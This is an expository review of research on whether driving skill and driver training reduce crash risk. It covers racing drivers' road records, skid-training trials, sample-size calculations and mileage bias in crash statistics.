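# Driving skill, driver training and crash risk: the evidence that skilled drivers crash no less

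## Driving skill, driving style and how crash risk is counted

Researchers have studied whether people who handle a car better have fewer crashes. The evidence includes the road records of racing drivers, trials that assign some learners to a course and others to none, and national crash figures from before and after a country made skid practice compulsory. Most studies since the 1970s have not found the safety advantage that most people expect skilled and trained drivers to have, and some have found that these drivers crash more.

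People often expect skilled drivers to crash less. In the early 1970s an editor of the American magazine *Road & Track* wrote that "the licensed racer is far safer than ordinary chaps", thanks to practised skills, mental ability and a keen interest in driving well. The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans quotes him in an early version of *Driver behavior* (1991) and adds that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) once considered a "Master Driver's License", with privileges for people of proven high skill. State licensing laws also favoured trained drivers. Williams, Preusser and Ledingham (2009), in *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*, noted that many American states licensed teenagers at 16 if they had taken driver education (a course for learners, often at high school) and made the rest wait until 18.

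Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010) wrote in *How can we produce safer new drivers?* that lay people are likely to say driver education and training produces safer new drivers, while researchers who know the literature are likely to say it doesn't. They cite seven major reviews from 1987 to 2006, all of which concluded that such training has little or no reliable direct effect on new drivers' crashes. In three American states, racing drivers who held a national competition licence had more crashes per year than ordinary drivers of the same age and sex.

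### What a driver can do and what a driver does do

Evans (2004), in *Driver behavior*, blames much of the confusion on a failure to separate what drivers can do from what they actually do. Driving skill, which Evans calls driver performance, is the ability to control the car, perceive, react and judge. Driving style, which Evans calls driver behaviour, is how a driver chooses to drive, including speed, following distance, overtaking and obeying the rules. For example, choosing to drive at 120 km/h is part of a driver's style, while keeping the car on the road at that speed takes skill. Sagberg and colleagues (2015) treat style as a set of habits that grow out of a person's dispositions and the norms and values around them.

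Skill is much easier to measure than style, because researchers can test it in a laboratory, in a simulator or on a test track. These tests don't show how somebody drives when late for work, so less is known about style, and Evans admits that its link with crash risk is hard to quantify. In one project, which the 1991 chapter describes, Evans and a colleague photographed oncoming cars from bridges over a freeway, measured the gap to the car in front, and used the number plates to look up the owners' driving records.

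A skilled driver can still have a risky style because driving is a self-paced task, meaning that drivers set the difficulty themselves. Evans takes the phrase from Näätänen and Summala (1976). Someone who learns to brake harder or corner better may keep to their old speed and gain a margin of safety. They may instead drive faster, overtake in tighter gaps or make more phone calls, and end up with no more margin than before.

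A small increase in speed can cancel the safety benefit of greater skill. Evans reports Swedish data from roads whose speed limits had changed, which fit a rule that crash risk rises with the square of average speed and fatal crash risk with its fourth power. If a course made drivers 10% less likely to crash at any given speed, then under this rule they would lose the whole benefit by driving about 5% faster, at 84 km/h instead of 80. For fatal crashes, an increase of under 3% would be enough. These figures are only a guide, because the rule describes average speeds on whole roads, not the speeds of individual drivers. Australian studies that reconstructed the speeds of individual cars found an even steeper rise in crash risk with speed.

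If self-pacing explains why skilled drivers crash no less, they should crash less where they cannot choose their own pace. Some evidence suggests that they do. Häkkinen found that the crash rates of Helsinki bus and streetcar drivers, in data from 1947 to 1973, correlated strongly with their scores on a series of performance tests. The 1991 chapter adds two later studies of bus drivers. In Calgary, drivers who processed information better in laboratory tests had fewer crashes at work. The British study found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

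Evans's explanation is that a timetable fixes the pace, so a better driver cannot use skill to drive faster. This is plausible, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Bus drivers in one city also cover similar distances on similar roads, which alone would make any effect of skill easier to see. Evans also accepts that crash rates rise as older drivers' abilities decline, but among drivers who are not old he finds no convincing evidence that measured performance is related to crashes.

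### Crashes per person, per licensed driver and per kilometre

Saying that one group crashes more than another means little without naming the denominator. Crashes per person counts everyone in the group, including those who never drive. A health department will care most about this figure, but it does not distinguish a group that drives well from one that hardly drives. Crashes per licensed driver leaves out people without a licence but still ignores distance. Crashes per kilometre (or per mile, in American and British work) accounts for distance, which is the main part of exposure. Exposure means how much, where and when a person drives, and so how often a crash is possible.

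Counting crashes per person or per mile can change a study's result. Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, describe a British trial from 1973 that randomly assigned students to different kinds of training or to none. The trained students had fewer crashes per person, but there was no difference per mile. They may have driven less, so the lower rate per person doesn't necessarily mean that training made their driving safer.

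Counting crashes per licensed driver has its own problem, because a course can affect who gets a licence and how soon. If it does, the licensed drivers in the trained and untrained groups are no longer comparable, even if the two groups matched perfectly at the start. Williams and colleagues conclude that comparing crashes per licensed driver is not a valid test of driver education. De Winter and Kovacsova (2016), in *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement*, consider the question still open. Williams and colleagues' position seems stronger for a government deciding whether to offer a course, because any resulting increase in the number of teenagers driving is one of the course's effects.

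Crash rates per kilometre also have weaknesses. Researchers have to estimate the distance driven, usually by asking drivers. Crettenden and Drummond (1994), in *The Young Driver Problem versus the Young Problem Driver*, pointed out that nobody then knew how reliable such estimates were. Using total distance also means counting a kilometre on a wet road at midnight the same as one on an empty motorway at noon.

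Crashes are no easier to count than distances. Official records, mostly from the police, include crashes that killed the driver and do not depend on what drivers later tell researchers, but they miss many minor crashes. They can also distort comparisons between groups. Crettenden and Drummond note that elderly people are more easily injured, so their crashes are recorded more often even if they crash no more than others. Self-reports include minor crashes that the police never hear about, but they leave out crashes that killed the driver, and people forget crashes, conceal them or disagree about what counts as one.

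Insurance claims cover a good deal of minor damage, but they omit crashes for which nobody claims, such as when a driver pays for the repair in cash. A claim may also be for a car that a whole family shares.

So figures from different sources rarely measure the same thing. Weast's *Teenagers*, a research summary from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives two results for raising the licensing age from 16 to 17. The fatal crash rate among people aged 15 to 17 was 13% lower, and collision claims per licensed driver aged 16 were 9% lower. Both are reductions, but they differ in crash severity, age group and denominator, so an average of the two would not be meaningful.

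A driver who is hit from behind while waiting at a red light could have done little to prevent the crash, however skilled or cautious. Such crashes depend largely on exposure, so including them makes any link between crashes and the driver's own qualities harder to detect. Some researchers therefore count only crashes in which the driver was at fault, which reflects those qualities better but leaves fewer crashes to analyse.

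Other researchers have used traffic violations, which were four times as common as crashes in one set of American data from 1965. Violations correlate only modestly with crashes, and a driver's record includes only the offences the police caught. A speeding ticket is also a direct record of driving style, so a study that uses tickets in place of crashes partly assumes that style is what matters.

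### How many drivers a trial needs

Most drivers have no crash in a given year, and this makes crashes hard to study. Suppose that 10% of untrained drivers crash during the period of a trial and that a course cuts this to 9%. One crash-involved driver in ten would be a respectable saving for a few hours of teaching. By convention a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists (its "power"), while it accepts a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none (its "significance level"). The standard formula for the number of people in each group is then

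n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.09 × 0.91)] / (0.10 − 0.09)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much the two crash rates would vary by chance. The formula gives about 13,500 people in each group, or 27,000 in all. Because it divides by the square of the difference between the rates, small effects take very large samples to detect. The study would need only about 3,200 people in each group if the course cut the rate from 10% to 8%, but about 55,000 if it cut the rate to 9.5%.

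NHTSA cites an estimate by Peck (2011) that a study would need 35,000 participants to detect a 10% reduction reliably. The formula gives a similar total, about 36,000, if the required power rises from 80% to 90%. Few studies of drivers are nearly this large. Even the best-known trial of American driver education, with 16,338 students in three groups, could detect only a difference of about 15% or more, according to Williams and colleagues. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would detect the fall from 10% to 9% about one time in eight, and the rest of the time the result would not be statistically significant even though the course worked.

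The study by Farmer and Wells shows that a null result can leave room for a sizeable effect. From 2,976 teenagers who had finished a driving school's basic course in Maryland, they chose about half at random and offered them a free 90-minute lesson in avoiding skids. Over about the next two years, each group had 100 police-reported crashes. The crash rate among those offered the lesson was 1.01 times the rate among the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.34, so the data fit a fall of nearly a quarter about as well as a rise of a third.

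A second difficulty was that only 234 of the 1,481 teenagers offered the lesson completed it. Farmer and Wells compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. This method, analysis by assignment, is the right one because teenagers who turn up for an extra lesson may be more careful to begin with. But it dilutes any effect of the lesson. If the lesson had halved the crashes of those who took it, the rate for the whole offered group would have fallen by only about 8%, far too little for this trial to detect. Farmer and Wells say that offering the course brought no measurable reduction in crashes, and that nobody can conclude from their data that completing it has no benefit.

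Besides the problem of size, a review from Queensland University of Technology, *Literature on driver training, motor sport, and crashes on public roads*, finds poor sampling, unsuitable comparison groups and short follow-up in these studies. The AAA Foundation's *Evaluation of Beginner Driver Education Programs Studies in Manitoba and Oregon* (2014) leaves open whether driver education has failed or the methods of evaluating it have. Flawed methods could plausibly have hidden a small benefit, but they are much less likely to have hidden a large one, because a course that halved the crashes of everyone assigned to it would have shown up in trials of ordinary size.

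### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that skill does not lower crashes is not true of every kind of skill. Helman and colleagues make an exception for hazard perception, the ability to read the road ahead and see danger early, because drivers who are better at it have fewer crashes. The claim is more defensible for vehicle control, which is what most people mean when they call somebody a good driver.

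Even if driver training courses do not lower crashes, skill could still matter a great deal. A course may teach the wrong skill or too little of the right one. The standard American course, for example, has long been 30 hours in a classroom and six behind the wheel. A course may also teach what it set out to teach without reducing crashes. De Winter and Kovacsova report that in the large American trial, students from the fuller of two courses did better than untrained students on a road test, but there was no consistent evidence that they had fewer crashes.

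The claim that training raises crashes is much stronger than the claim that it has no benefit, because it requires evidence of harm. It also covers two different mechanisms. Roberts and Kwan (2001), in a systematic review of driver education in schools, found no evidence that it reduces crash involvement. They suggested that it may modestly increase the share of teenagers who crash, because it leads them to get licences earlier. This could happen even if the training made nobody a worse driver. Weast writes that skid control and other advanced training "seem to increase crash risk", especially among young men, and offers overconfidence as a possible reason. If so, the added risk would come from how trained drivers drive, and raising the licensing age would not address it.

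No single kind of study can settle all three claims. The main designs are these:

- Comparisons of driving records set racing drivers and other experts beside ordinary drivers. They can show whether skilled people crash less, but not whether skill is the reason.
- Randomised trials assign people by lot to a course or to none, and can show what the offer of a course causes, if enough people take part.
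- Studies of a change in the law compare crashes before and after training becomes compulsory. They can show the effect on a whole population, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.
- Before-and-after tests of the pupils on a course can show what it does to their skill and their confidence, though not to their crashes.
- Questionnaire studies relate drivers' accounts of their own skill and style to their crash histories, and can show which of the two goes with crashes, as far as drivers remember and tell the truth.
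- Observations of drivers whose car or ability has just improved can show whether they spend the improvement on speed.

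## Road crash and violation records of racing drivers and other experts

Few people control a car better than racing drivers, so their road records are a strong test of the belief that skilled drivers crash less. *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* (Williams and O'Neill, 1974) compared the records of Sports Car Club of America national competition licence holders on public roads in Florida, New York and Texas with those of other drivers of the same age and sex.

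### Licensed racing drivers in three American states

Williams and O'Neill had in mind the Master Driver's License that NHTSA was considering. If exceptional skill made anyone safe enough to deserve special privileges, national racing licence holders should have been that safe.

Williams and O'Neill compared 447 racing drivers with 1,053 other drivers. They matched each racing driver in Florida with one comparison driver, and each racing driver in New York and Texas with three. If every racing driver had a full set of matches, the totals imply 144 racing drivers in Florida and 303 in New York and Texas combined. The racing drivers were 35 or 36 years old on average, and only four were women.

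Heesch and Ng (2017) give the results by state in *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes*, the Queensland review that also criticised the design of many training studies. Racing drivers had the higher figure in every cell of the lower half of this table. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ.

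| | Florida | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison drivers per racing driver | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Matched on | age, sex, race | age, sex, licence type | age, sex, area |
| Years of records | 1966–1972 | 1965–1972 | 1967–1972 |
| Crashes | p = 0.02 | p = 0.001 | p > 0.10 |
| Speeding violations | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Other moving violations | p > 0.10 | p > 0.10 | p > 0.10 |
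| Non-moving violations | not significant | p = 0.002 | not significant |

Williams and O'Neill used a conditional binomial test. In New York there were three comparison drivers for every racing driver, so if both groups were equally likely to crash, the racing drivers should have had about a quarter of all the crashes. The test gives the probability that chance alone would make their share differ from a quarter by at least as much as it did.

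The abstract of the 1974 paper reports that racing drivers had more crashes and more of all three kinds of violation in every state. The later review reports that only speeding was significantly higher in all three states. Both statements are correct, because the abstract describes the direction of each difference and the review describes which differences are too large to put down to chance. The evidence on speeding is therefore very strong. The evidence on other moving violations, such as running a red light, is weak, because racing drivers would come out higher in all three states about one time in eight even if the groups did not differ.

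Evans points out that the racing drivers had higher rates in all 12 comparisons (four measures in three states). If each comparison were equally likely to go either way and independent of the others, this would happen once in 4,096 tries. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because the same people supply all four figures in a state, and someone who gets speeding tickets may well get other kinds too. The result for crashes rests mainly on Florida and New York. The racing drivers in Texas also had a higher crash rate, but the Texas figures would not be convincing on their own.

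Evans gives more weight to the crashes than to the tickets. The crash records are hard to reconcile with the argument that racing drivers speed safely because they are better at getting out of trouble, whereas the tickets are compatible with it. Racing enthusiasts may also get more speeding tickets because police pay more attention to the sort of car they own. But that attention should also have raised their other moving violations, which were not clearly higher.

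The racing drivers also drove further than the comparison drivers, by their own estimates. Williams and O'Neill knew how far part of the New York sample had driven in the previous year, and the extra distance did not account for all the extra crashes and violations. They considered the mileage data too limited for firm conclusions.

Williams and O'Neill concluded that their results cast "considerable doubt" on the Master Driver's License. This seems right regardless of why racing drivers crash more, because an agency that gave privileges to people with proven racing skill would be favouring a group with a worse record than average. Williams and O'Neill also urged caution about assuming that the crash-avoidance techniques taught in advanced courses lead to fewer crashes. On that question, it does matter why racing drivers crash more, because most people who take such a course would never have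 chosen to race.

### Motor sport participants in the Queensland survey

Heesch and Ng found six studies of motor sport and road safety for their review. Only Williams and O'Neill's took its crash data from official records, while the other five asked people about their own driving. Heesch and Ng then did the same on a much larger scale in *Associations between advanced driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and collisions* (2017).

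They recruited racers by email through the Confederation of Australian Motor Sport (CAMS), which licenses them, and other drivers through the magazine and newsletter of a motoring club, the Royal Automobile Club of Queensland (RACQ). Too few of the people who replied had neither raced nor taken an advanced course. Heesch and Ng therefore added drivers from an online panel that a market-research company ran, and the company chose panel members to match the racers in age, sex and type of area. This produced four groups:

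- 3,050 people who had taken part in four-wheeled motor sport as drivers or passengers
- 663 graduates of advanced driver training who had not taken part in motor sport
- 588 motoring-club members with neither
- 806 panel members with neither

All of them reported whether, in the previous five years, they had been the driver in a collision that injured somebody or caused more than 1,000 Australian dollars of damage. The table gives the percentage in each group who had, overall and by annual driving distance.

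| Group | All | Under 10,000 km | 10,000 to 20,000 km | 20,000 km or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor sport participants | 17.2 | 13.3 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Advanced training graduates | 14.5 | 8.9 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| Motoring-club controls | 16.8 | 13.7 | 18.9 | 18.1 |
| Panel controls | 11.4 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 19.3 |

The racers look worse than the panel in the overall column, but about half the gap is due to how far they drove. 51% of the racers drove at least 20,000 km a year, compared with 21% of the panel. Racers and controls did not differ significantly among people who drove least or most. Heesch and Ng found a significant difference only in the middle distance band, and only between the racers and the panel. In that band, 179 racers had crashed and 903 had not, compared with 27 and 265 in the panel, so the racers' odds of a crash were almost twice as high. Age, sex, attitudes to driving,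 place of residence and type of licence did not explain the difference.

Chance does not easily explain the racers' apparent disadvantage. Heesch and Ng made six comparisons, using three distance bands and two control groups, which raises the likelihood of a chance finding, but the p-value of 0.003 would pass even a strict correction for six tests. The panel's figures are odd, however. Crash involvement normally rises with distance, as it does among the racers, but panel members in the middle band crashed no more than those who drove least. The difference may reflect an unusually low figure for the panel more than anything about racers.

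Neither control group is ideal. The panel resembled the racers in age and sex, but 43% of the motoring-club group were women and more than a quarter were under 35. The motoring-club members had also chosen to answer a survey about driving, and 64% of them said they were interested in motor sport, compared with 35% of the panel. Comparing them with racers may therefore understate how much racers differ from the general public.

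Similarly, graduates of advanced training crashed about as often as both control groups in every distance band. When Heesch and Ng counted only "potentially at-fault" collisions, graduates in the middle band did worse than the panel. This measure deserves little weight because Heesch and Ng had not asked who was at fault. They instead counted a crash as potentially the driver's fault if police had charged that driver with any offence in the same five years, even one unrelated to the crash.

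Heesch and Ng had usable answers from 5,413 people, but their four groups add up to 5,107. The other 306 had probably taken an advanced course within the previous five years. Heesch and Ng left out recent graduates so that the training would come before any crash they analysed. Consistent with this, only about 5% of the graduates who had trained after getting a full licence had done so in the last five years, against 27% of the motor sport participants. Subtracting the four groups from the published totals shows that 40% of the 306 were under 35, against 12% of the graduate group, and that 18% had been the driver in a crash. If they were recent graduates, including them would raise the share of the graduate group who had crashed from 14.5% to 15.7%. AIMSS, the motor sport institute, accepts in its own summary, *Association Between Advanced Driver Training, Involvement in Four-Wheeled Motor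 Sport, and Crashes* (2018), that the cut-off made it impossible to assess the effect of training on young drivers.

The Australian Institute of Motor Sport Safety (AIMSS) and the motoring club funded the survey and advised on its design. The results do not appear to be biased in the sport's favour, since racers came out no safer than anyone else. The funding may have had more effect on how people answered, because the information sheet told them that the findings would help the "advocacy work" of CAMS and the motoring club. This gave racers some reason not to report a crash.

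The racers were also a more mixed group than Williams and O'Neill's. Some had raced abroad, while others had only driven around cones in a car park at club events. About a third had held a national or international licence. The estimates are imprecise. Among people who drove 20,000 km or more, the panel's odds of a crash were 1.01 times the racers', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.53. These data are therefore consistent with racing experience lowering the odds of a crash by about a third or raising them by about half.

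### Stock cars and touring cars

Heesch and Ng also found that, among the racers, those who had raced stock cars had 3.56 times the odds of a road crash of those who had not. Those who had raced touring cars had 40% lower odds than those who had not (odds ratio 0.60). The survey report's conclusions give this reduction as 67%, and AIMSS repeats the figure, but it does not fit the survey's own analysis, in which the confidence interval extends only to a 60% reduction. The 67% probably came from mistakenly reversing the comparison, since people who had not raced touring cars had 67% higher odds than those who had.

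AIMSS also describes the dangerous category as "speedway stock car racing", but the questionnaire listed speedway and stock cars separately, and the higher odds were for stock cars. Only 2.4% of the participants, or about 73 people, had raced them. Since the survey covered 18 kinds of motor sport, one would be expected to look significant by chance. The stock car result (p = 0.001) is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the touring car result (p = 0.01) is less secure.

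If both results are real, drivers' road records vary with the type of racing they do, and skill in handling a car at speed cannot fully explain those records, because both sports demand it. Heesch and Ng say they cannot tell whether the difference comes from the personalities of people who choose each sport or from what drivers learn in it.

Two other associations in the survey are weak evidence that training helps. Racers with no motor sport training before the five-year period had 1.5 times the crash odds of those who had trained at least ten years earlier, but the overall effect of when racers trained was not significant (p = 0.08). Among graduates of advanced courses, those with less than eight hours at the wheel in training before their full licence had 2.65 times the odds of those with more, but the interval is wide (1.04 to 6.80). Training may not explain either difference, because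 people who trained long ago have also been driving for longer, and people who sign up for a longer course may be more careful anyway.

### Racing fans and street racers

The smaller studies that Heesch and Ng review mostly concern people with an interest in racing, many of whom had never raced. Warn, Tranter and Kingham (2004) questioned 158 men under 25 in Christchurch, New Zealand. Their measure of "involvement" included watching races on television as well as driving in them. The more involved men reported riskier driving, largely because they were more accepting of speeding. They were also more likely to take part in illegal street racing. Some of the men were still at school and may not have had a licence.

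Tranter and Warn (2008) sent questionnaires to 5,000 households in Queanbeyan, New South Wales, and received 478 usable replies from drivers aged 25 or over. After adjusting for age, education and thrill-seeking, they found no direct link between being a racing fan and speeding offences. They did find an indirect link, in that fans were more tolerant of speeding and people who tolerated speeding reported more offences. Only about one household in ten replied, so the sample may not represent even Queanbeyan's drivers.

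Wymbs and colleagues (2013) asked young men in Pittsburgh about road accidents and compared those who often took part in motor sport with those who rarely did. Motor sport included riding trail bikes and all-terrain vehicles as well as driving racing cars. Among the 221 men who had had attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as children, frequent participants were more likely to have been in an accident. Among the 139 men without ADHD, frequent participants were more likely to have been cited for a driving offence, but not more likely to have been in an accident. A difference in accidents could easily go undetected in a group this small, so this result doesn't show that motor sport is harmless for men without ADHD.

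A Canadian survey gives another reason to be careful about using bad driving habits as a proxy for crashes. Yildirim-Yenier and colleagues (2015) recruited 366 people through car clubs and racing websites. Those who approved of street racing and stunt driving reported more speeding and aggression, and people who drove that way reported more citations but not more collisions. In the Queensland survey, the correlation between offences and crashes was only 0.07.

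These studies provide little evidence about the effect of skill, because a racing fan may not be a good driver and a street racer may have had no training. People who race illegally have also shown that they will break the law on a public road. Licensed racers have a legal place to drive fast, so their records should be kept separate from those of street racers.

### Pilots and driving teachers

Some experts have good road records. In figures that Evans cites, pilots had the third-lowest road crash rate among 40 occupations, although he had earlier repeated the conventional wisdom that they crash more than average. Flying an aeroplane and driving a car take different skills, so the figures cannot show that better car control makes people safer. Pilots may crash less because of the habits they bring to the road, the kind of person an airline hires, or how little they drive while away from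 home.

Evans expects skill to make airliners safer, as it seems to do for timetabled buses. If pilots do crash less in their own cars too, it is probably because they choose to drive differently from other people. Evans quotes a sea captain's remark that a superior seaman uses his judgement to stay out of situations that would require his skill. Such judgement may be more typical of pilots than quick reactions.

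Driving teachers are more plausibly experts at ordinary driving than racing drivers are. In a thesis on driving teachers in 334 Californian school districts, Lorenzen compared their records with those of Californian drivers in general, using a 1964 state study. The teachers had significantly fewer accidents and convictions. But the women teachers had significantly more of both than other women drivers, and Lorenzen declined to draw a firm conclusion about the whole group.

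Driving teachers' good records have several possible explanations besides skill. The general population includes teenagers, who crash far more than adults, whereas driving teachers are all past their teens. Schools may turn down applicants with bad records, and teachers may drive more carefully because they could lose their jobs over a bad record. The result for women could be due to exposure, if women who taught driving in the 1960s drove much more than most other women. The teachers' record is compatible with skill making people safer, but Lorenzen's comparison is a weaker test than Williams and O'Neill's, which at least matched drivers on age and sex.

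### Whether racing changes drivers or attracts risk-takers

Evans gives two possible explanations for the American result. Racing drivers may use the skill they gain to drive more aggressively on the road, or people who already take high risks may be drawn to racing. He thinks it improbable that racing drivers would have crashed even more without their extra skill, but he offers no evidence against this, and the records cannot rule it out. If risk-takers are drawn to racing, the fair comparison would be with people who take similar risks but never raced, and neither Williams and O'Neill nor Heesch and Ng had such a group.

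There is good evidence that people who race differ from others before they start. In the Queensland survey, 86% of the racers said they had been interested in motor sport as children, compared with 32% of the panel. The racers also scored slightly higher on general risk-taking, at 1.19 on a scale from 1 to 3, against about 1.1 in the other groups. A childhood interest in motor sport is not the same as a liking for danger, so these figures show that racers select themselves but not that this explains their crashes.

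The evidence that racing changes people is weaker. Heesch and Ng take the New Zealand study to suggest that involvement in motor sport makes young men more accepting of speeding. But Warn and colleagues measured involvement and attitudes at the same time, and young men who already liked speed would be more likely to watch racing. The Queensland racers were also more accepting of speeding than the other groups, and 29% of them had a speeding offence in the previous five years, against 14% of the panel, but these results fit either explanation.

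The dates in the American study count somewhat against the idea that racing alone caused the extra crashes and violations. Williams and O'Neill took their list of competition licence holders from 1971, but the driving records began between 1965 and 1967, so some of the crashes and tickets probably date from before the driver was licensed to race. Comparing each driver's record before and after the first competition licence would help to separate the two explanations, because racing could not have caused extra crashes that were already present beforehand.

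## How mileage and self-selection distort comparisons

Racing drivers tend to drive further than other people, and they have all chosen to race. Both facts affect how their crash records compare with everyone else's. Dividing crashes by distance corrects for the extra driving only if someone who drives twice as far can expect twice as many crashes, and in practice the increase is much smaller.

### Why crashes rise more slowly than distance

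Janke (1991) argued in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk* that crash rates per mile make people who drive little, such as teenagers and the elderly, look more dangerous than they are. They do much of their driving on congested city streets, with oncoming traffic and side turnings. High-mileage drivers cover most of their distance on freeways, where driving is simpler and crashes per mile are much rarer. Equally competent drivers who drove different distances would therefore have different crash rates per mile. Researchers now call this distortion low-mileage bias.

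In British data, crashes per mile fall steeply as mileage rises. Maycock, Lockwood and Lester (1991), in *The accident liability of car drivers*, analysed questionnaires from just over 18,500 drivers. The men who drove least averaged 1,490 miles and reported 0.119 crashes a year, while those who drove most averaged 42,350 miles and reported 0.260 crashes. The second group drove 28 times as far but crashed only about twice as often, so they had about 6 crashes per million miles, compared with about 80 for the first group. After allowing for age, experience and several other factors, Maycock and colleagues estimated that crashes rise with distance to the power 0.279, so a driver who doubles their mileage would have about 21% more crashes.

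*Driver mileage and accident involvement* (2022), a research synthesis, gives a somewhat steeper curve. It rates most of the studies as weak and their results as highly inconsistent. But the few that control for at least some other influences consistently show crashes rising less than in proportion to distance, roughly with its square root. Doubling the distance would then mean about 41% more crashes.

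Safer roads are only one possible reason why high-mileage drivers crash less per mile. The paper *If you double your mileage do you double your accident risk* lists three others: practice may make these drivers better, poor drivers may avoid driving, and people who drive a lot may take extra care. If frequent drivers crash less because they use safer roads, a fair comparison should adjust for that. But if practice has made them more skilled, adjusting for that practice removes part of the effect that the comparison is meant to measure.

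The British data give Janke's explanation only limited support. Men who drove most did 33% of their driving on motorways, compared with 14% for men who drove least, but adding road type to the model hardly changed the exponent. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because drivers had estimated the shares themselves. In the model, a motorway mile was also 88% as risky as a mile in a built-up area, compared with 14% in national injury figures. Maycock and colleagues suspected that the form of their model might explain this difference.

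Janke's pattern may not hold in the countryside either. *Are rural older drivers subject to low‐mileage bias?* used GPS travel diaries from 60 rural drivers aged 54 to 92. Those who drove more did a larger share of their driving on urban streets. The sample was small and not random, but the finding makes sense because people who live on quiet roads have to travel to reach busy ones.

Rolison and Moutari (2017), in *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, tested for mileage bias in American driver deaths from 2002 to 2012. Per mile, men aged 70 or over died at 1.73 times the rate of men in their sixties, and women aged 70 or over died at 2.08 times the rate of women in their sixties. Rolison and Moutari then replaced mileage with an index that multiplies minutes per mile by the number of trips, because slow driving and frequent short trips suggest urban roads.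 With this index, the ratios fell to 1.09 for men and 1.22 for women.

This index probably corrects too much, because two people who make the same number of trips at the same speed get the same score even if one drives twice as far. Even after the correction, the youngest male drivers, aged 16 to 20, had 2.88 times the death rate of men in their sixties, down from 3.90 times before it.

Some of the apparent bias may come from drivers misjudging their mileage. *Older driver estimates of driving exposure compared to in-vehicle data* reports that 45% of older drivers in a Canadian project chose the wrong distance category. Among them, drivers in the lowest category consistently underestimated their distance, and those in the highest consistently overestimated it. Someone who drives 8,000 km but reports 4,000 appears to have twice their true crash rate per kilometre. These errors make crash rates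 appear to fall more steeply with distance than they do.

The choice of measure can change whether men or women appear to crash more. In the British survey, men in their thirties reported 26% more crashes per year than women of the same age, but women reported nearly twice as many per mile because the men drove more than twice as far. When Maycock and colleagues compared men and women over 30 who drove the same distance, the women had only about 10% fewer crashes.

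### A worked example

Suppose that a group of skilled drivers has 1.3 times as many crashes per person as a group of ordinary drivers, and that the skilled drivers cover 25,000 km a year against 15,000. If crashes rise with distance to the power b, the ratio after adjusting for distance is

1.3 ÷ (25,000 ÷ 15,000)^b

The result depends heavily on b:

| Value of b | Assumption | Skilled drivers' crashes after adjustment |
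|---|---|---|
| 0 | Distance makes no difference (crashes per person) | 30% more |
| 0.279 | Estimate by Maycock and colleagues | 13% more |
| 0.4 | A value between the two published estimates | 6% more |
| 0.5 | Crashes rise with the square root of distance | 1% more |
| 1 | Crashes rise in proportion to distance (crashes per km) | 22% fewer |

The skilled drivers have 30% more crashes per person but 22% fewer per kilometre, for the same driving. They count as safer only if b is above about 0.51. Both published estimates are below that, which would make the skilled drivers 1% or 6% worse. Most studies could not detect differences nearly that small, so nobody could say with confidence from these figures which group was safer.

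This also affects how to read the records of racing drivers. If they drive further than other people, crashes per person overstate their risk and crashes per kilometre understate it. The Queensland survey compared people in the same distance band, so it didn't need a value for b, but it still relied on drivers' own estimates of distance. Janke preferred induced exposure, which estimates how much each group is on the road from how often its members are the innocent party in a crash. This method needs no mileage figures, but it does need reliable records of fault.

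### The free skid lesson in Maryland

Even perfect mileage data would not solve the problem of self-selection. People who choose a safety course may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their crashes, such as how cautious they are or how closely their parents supervise them. The Maryland trial shows this clearly, because teenagers were chosen at random to be offered a lesson, but they and their parents decided whether to accept it.

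The lesson normally cost $225. It used a car with hydraulic outriggers that reduced its wheels' grip, so that students could feel a loss of control at 10 to 20 mph in an empty parking lot. Instructors taught students to avoid skids by slowing down and steering smoothly. Farmer and Wells mailed the free offer to students aged 16 or 17. Of these, 1,142 declined and 105 accepted but didn't book or didn't turn up, so 16% completed the lesson.

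The table gives police-reported crashes and moving violations per 100,000 days since the end of basic driver education. Farmer and Wells used days because they didn't know how far each student had driven, or even when each had got a licence.

| Group | Students | Crashes | Crash rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the lesson | 234 | 12 | 6.7 | 19.0 |
| Had the offer but did not complete the lesson | 1,247 | 88 | 9.1 | 26.8 |
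| Everyone with the offer | 1,481 | 100 | 8.7 | 25.6 |
| No offer | 1,495 | 100 | 8.6 | 22.4 |

Students who completed the lesson had a crash rate 26% below that of students who turned it down and 22% below that of students who weren't offered it. But when Farmer and Wells compared all the students who were offered the lesson with all those who weren't, the difference disappeared.

A simple calculation suggests that self-selection explains all of the lesson's apparent benefit. Because Farmer and Wells made the offers at random, the group without an offer should have contained about the same share of students who would have taken the lesson. If the rest of that group crashed at the same rate as those who turned the lesson down, 9.1, then the students who would have taken it must have had a rate of about 6.2 for the whole group to average 8.6. Those who did take the lesson had a rate of 6.7,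 so they did no better than similar students who were never offered it.

The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only 12 crashes among those who took the lesson. In a related calculation, Farmer and Wells scaled up the difference between the two randomised groups to allow for the low take-up. They estimated that the crash rate with the lesson was 1.06 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 7.59. That range extends from an 85% lower crash rate to one more than seven times as high.

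The data on moving violations show how unreliable such estimates are. Students who were offered the lesson, whether or not they took it, had 14% more violations than students who were not offered it. Scaling this difference up to account for low take-up suggests that the lesson multiplied violations by 2.5. But the excess came from students who were offered the lesson and never took it. They had 22 alcohol citations, for example, while those who completed the lesson had none and the group without an offer had eight. The calculation that gave 6.2 for crashes gives a negative rate for violations, which is impossible. Chance is the most likely explanation, and the confidence interval for the 14% difference includes no difference.

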